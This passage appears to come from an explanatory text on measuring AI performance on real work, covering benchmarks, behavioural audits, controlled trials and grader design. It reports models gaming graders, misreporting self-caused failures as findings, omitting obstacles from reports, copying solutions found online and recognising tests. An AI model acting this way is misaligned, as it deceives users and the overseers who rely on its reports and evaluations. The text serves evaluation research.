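Grading a single model takes about one person-year of work. Each model made three attempts at each of the 220 tasks, and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons at just over an hour each. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so the gap is small partly because professionals often disagree. The researchers still recommend human graders.

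A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are. A report with a dull layout and a report with invented revenue figures each count as one loss, though only the second could ruin a client. The tasks also come with full instructions, whereas a real consultant may spend days finding out what the client wants. When the researchers removed some of the context, the models did worse.

The instructions given to a model also affect its score. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to check its work carefully and look at the finished pages, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by about five points. GPT-5 could already look at its pages, but it seldom did so without the instruction.

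A similar method can give very different results on other work. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio, and human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as a paid professional's. The data company Scale AI, which helped develop the index, reported that the best agent in 2025 succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. More than a third of the failures included incomplete or unusable files, such as videos that stopped partway through. Somebody who had seen only one of the two benchmarks in 2025 would have thought AI either nearly equal to professionals, based on GDPval, or almost useless, based on the freelance index. Newer models do substantially better on the index, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

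Researchers also disagree about which occupations to test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing them by share of GDP is a mistake, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their own benchmark covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and biology, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. This is reasonable for tracking leading models, but the results don't help an estate agent decide whether to pay for one.

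Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* argues for choosing tasks that people do regularly and checking from time to time how well AI can do them. In October 2026 the group reported results for six models on 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements in Epoch's rubrics.

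Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a manager would have rejected every one of these pieces or sent it back for revision, so a 65% score doesn't mean that Epoch could hand over 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' responses so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A grader who checked only for a method, results and a conclusion could have passed the report.

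In November Epoch tested six models again, this time including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee. This is good evidence that a model can top a combined index and still not be ready to work alone at Epoch. It is weaker evidence about other workplaces, because Epoch used a small set of its own tasks and set the standard itself.

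Epoch also removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task keeps the test informative about the remaining work. But if Epoch removes every task that models master, the average score could stay at 65% while AI takes over more of the work.

### Reading transcripts for faults nobody listed

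Suppose two assistants write equally good sales reports, but one of them read employees' private email to find the figures. A client who compares only the reports won't know this. In an open-ended behavioural audit, people or models look for this kind of fault by putting a system in varied situations and reading the transcripts, which record everything it wrote and did.

METR did something similar on a small scale in its 2025 coding study. While checking attempts that had passed every test, its staff noticed that the agent had sometimes found the human developer's solution online. They then read all of the agent's other attempts at those tasks, found a few more cases and excluded them. If METR had relied on the tests alone, it would have counted the copied solutions as successes.

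Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, automates much of this work. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the model will hide a mistake from its employer". One AI model, the auditor, invents a situation, plays the people in it and makes up the results when the tested model tries to use software. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different message. Another model, the judge, scores the transcripts for qualities such as deception and flattery, and people can read the most worrying ones.

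The phone company could ask the auditor to play customers in different moods and give the assistant an account record with a refund date six weeks away. Within hours it would have hundreds of conversations, including some that its own staff would not have thought of. These might reveal failures that no list of tests for refund dates would include. For instance, the auditor might play a customer who asks the assistant to keep a complaint secret from the customer's husband, and the assistant might agree and then copy him into the reply.

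Anthropic includes results from automated audits in its system cards, the documents developers publish about new models. Other developers' cards also describe behaviour that a grader of finished work would miss. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An employer who read only the models' reports might well prefer these two, since work looks better when the report mentions no obstacles.

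An audit can show that a fault exists, but it gives a poor estimate of how common the fault is. If an auditor sets out to provoke lies and gets 30 in 1,000 conversations, the rate among ordinary customers could be far lower than 3%. It could also be higher, if real customers pressure the assistant in ways the auditor never tried. To estimate the rate, the company would have to read a random sample of real conversations, with its customers' consent.

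A model may also realise that a test situation is invented. OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz argues that if tests are becoming more misleading, similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. This is plausible but uncertain, because a model can recognise a test without behaving differently.

The auditor and the judge can also have blind spots, and these may overlap if the same company trained both. A judge that rewards warm reassurance as good customer service will give a false promise a high mark, so nobody will read the transcript. People should also read some of the transcripts that the judge scored highly. Reading 50 would take one person about a day, at about ten minutes each.

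### People with and without the system

The closest AI equivalent to measuring a teacher's value added is a controlled trial, in which researchers decide at random who may use a system, or which tasks they may use it for, and compare the results. The Turkish school trial and the study of medical advice both compared people in this way.

METR ran such a trial in early 2025 with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. It randomly chose, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Becker (2025) recounts in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* that the developers took longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The slowdown surprised METR because leading models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. A benchmark gives full marks for code that passes its tests, while the trial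 also counted the time people spent writing instructions, waiting for the model and repairing its work.

That slowdown is now a historical result about early-2025 tools. METR began a larger follow-up and reported in 2026 that developers' reluctance to work without AI had made the new estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than in the first trial, but couldn't say how much.

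To see how much this kind of selection can matter, suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and doesn't affect the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer leaves 40 of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, only ten of the remaining 60 benefit, and the measured saving is about 8%. Even perfect random assignment can't correct for tasks that never entered the trial.

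Trials also need a lot of people or tasks. As a rough rule, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome, or $p(1-p)$ when a share $p$ of attempts succeed. Suppose the phone company's staff give customers the right refund date in 80% of replies, and the managers hope an assistant will raise this to 90%. They would need about 200 replies in each group. If the assistant raised it only to 82%, they would need more than 6,000. They might also need a new trial each time the vendor changed the model.

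Trials can also miss things. If the developers in METR's trial had finished sooner with AI but left code that was harder to maintain, comparing working times would not have shown the problem. Trials are most useful for harms or benefits that depend on how people use a system, provided the researchers know which outcome to record and can wait long enough to see it.

### Stating the claim before looking for evidence

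All these methods cost money, so it helps to work out which one a decision requires. Salaudeen and colleagues propose starting with the claim someone wants to make. The evaluator first asks whether the claim is about something directly measurable or about a construct such as honesty, and then whether it goes beyond the property that was measured. Finally, the evaluator asks whether the evidence supports the claim directly or only through another construct, as when someone infers mathematical reasoning from Olympiad results and then predicts textbook results from that inference.

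Suppose the phone company checks refund dates and finds that its assistant gave the right date in 96% of last spring's billing disputes. This directly supports the claim that the assistant can find correct dates in similar tickets. The managers need more evidence to claim that the assistant is honest with customers. Salaudeen and colleagues list five kinds of validity, and the table applies each to this broader claim.

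| Kind of validity | Question | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tests cover the relevant cases? | Questions about fees, faults and contracts |
| Criterion | Do the results agree with a trusted measure? | Experienced staff's checks of live replies |
| Construct | Do they measure honesty, or only skill at finding dates? | Replies where a false answer would please the customer |
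| External | Do they hold in other settings? | Telephone calls and other languages |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the results? | Effects of paying the vendor for correct dates |

The managers can use the last column to decide what to do next. A behavioural audit could collect replies from situations where a lie would please the customer, which a trial would do poorly. If they can't afford any of this, they can still make the narrower claim about refund dates.

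A few people could fill in such a table in an afternoon, so this method takes far less work than the others. But it produces no new evidence, and it depends on somebody naming the broader claim. The phone company's managers first left honesty out of their definition of good service, and a table for "resolves problems quickly" might have omitted it too. A vendor might also leave an awkward row blank.

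Outside reviewers can help evaluate what benchmarks leave out if developers publish enough detail. In October 2026 Epoch AI announced reviews of eight benchmarks. It graded one as verified and three as flawed, and didn't have enough information to reach a verdict on the other four, according to Mantell and Stewart.

### When the judge becomes the target

Human experts are too slow to grade all the attempts a model makes during training, so developers use rubrics and model judges. METR suggests that if these judges can give useful rewards for documentation and code quality, the gap between automatic tests and human review may not last. This is reasonable, since a judge that penalised black squares in PDFs would have given GPT-5 useful feedback during training.

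But every judge makes mistakes, and training or selection can favour attempts that benefit from them. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus an unrelated error, and both vary equally from one answer to the next:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{error}$$

A company generates several answers and keeps the one its judge scores highest. If true quality and the judge's error both have a standard deviation of 1, then on average half of the increase in score comes from better quality and half from error in the answer's favour. Choosing the best of four answers raises the score by about 1.46 points and true quality by 0.73. Choosing the best of 100 raises them by about 3.55 and 1.77 respectively. Quality is higher with 100 answers, but the judge overrates the chosen answer by 1.77 points instead of 0.73.

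This is a mild case, because the errors were unrelated to quality. If the judge gives confident promises high scores and can't check refund dates, its errors will favour dishonest answers, and strong selection could reduce honesty. Training can do more damage than selection, because a model can learn to make those promises more often.

Something like this may already be happening with leading models. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one blogger's impression and doesn't show what OpenAI trained the model on. But the article also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the company has more work to do to make the models "nice to work with", a shortcoming that their strong benchmark results would not have revealed.

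Rubrics written by people also have gaps, and the way a tester adds up the points can introduce another. If a report must meet 20 requirements and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, its average rubric score is 90%, but only about 12% of its reports meet every requirement. In AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 long office projects, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric score of any model in June 2026 but met every requirement on just 3% of the tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* adds that stronger models' mistakes are harder to notice, because these models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that appear only when somebody combines several sources.

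Test makers can also give some faults more weight than others. On a legal benchmark described by IBTimes UK, a submission with an invented citation or another serious factual error scores zero on the main measure, however well written it is. Messick's minimum marks for prerequisite skills work similarly. The phone company could fail any reply that contains a false refund date. This prevents politeness from making up for a lie, but only for the kinds of lie the rubric's writer anticipated.

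### Keeping human judgements useful

Developers can keep some judgements out of training. The phone company's vendor might train the model on ratings from one group of graders and use a second group's ratings only for evaluation. The second group can then notice if the model has merely learned what the first group likes. This leaves the vendor with less good training data, and the held-out ratings are tempting to use when the next version is late.

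The separation is also hard to maintain. If the vendor builds 20 versions and releases the one the second group likes best, it starts to select for that group's mistakes too. This pressure is much weaker than that of training on thousands of ratings, but it increases with every round. An outside organisation could hold the judgements and tell the vendor only whether a version is acceptable, though the vendor would then learn less about what to fix.

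Refreshing the tasks stops a model from relying on remembered answers, but it does less about a judge's tastes. A grader who likes confident promises will still like them in next month's tickets. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest refreshing the standard of comparison too, by replacing the human work with work by increasingly strong models, so that the test has no upper limit. That would keep the ranking useful, but a win would no longer mean that the work was as good as a professional's.

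Neither remedy helps when a tester notices a fault that no metric measures. In that case, the tester's warning must be able to stop a release, as OpenAI promised after it overruled the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off. This third remedy is the most important for omitted dimensions, but it will sometimes block a good model. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted, and research on expert judgement gives further reason not to treat every expert's overall impression as final.

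A company can reduce false alarms by requiring some agreement among testers. Suppose five testers try each new version separately. Each has a 10% chance of objecting to a good version and a 50% chance of noticing a serious fault in a bad one.

| Objections needed to stop the release | Good models stopped | Bad models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 97% |
| Two | 8% | 81% |
| Three | 1% | 50% |

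Requiring two objections seems sensible for a customer service assistant, where an unnecessary delay costs money and the company can withdraw a faulty version quickly. If a fault could cause irreversible harm, a single objection should be enough to delay the release while others investigate. The testers must also write down their views before they talk to each other or see the benchmark scores. Otherwise they may dismiss what they noticed after hearing a confident colleague or seeing good scores.
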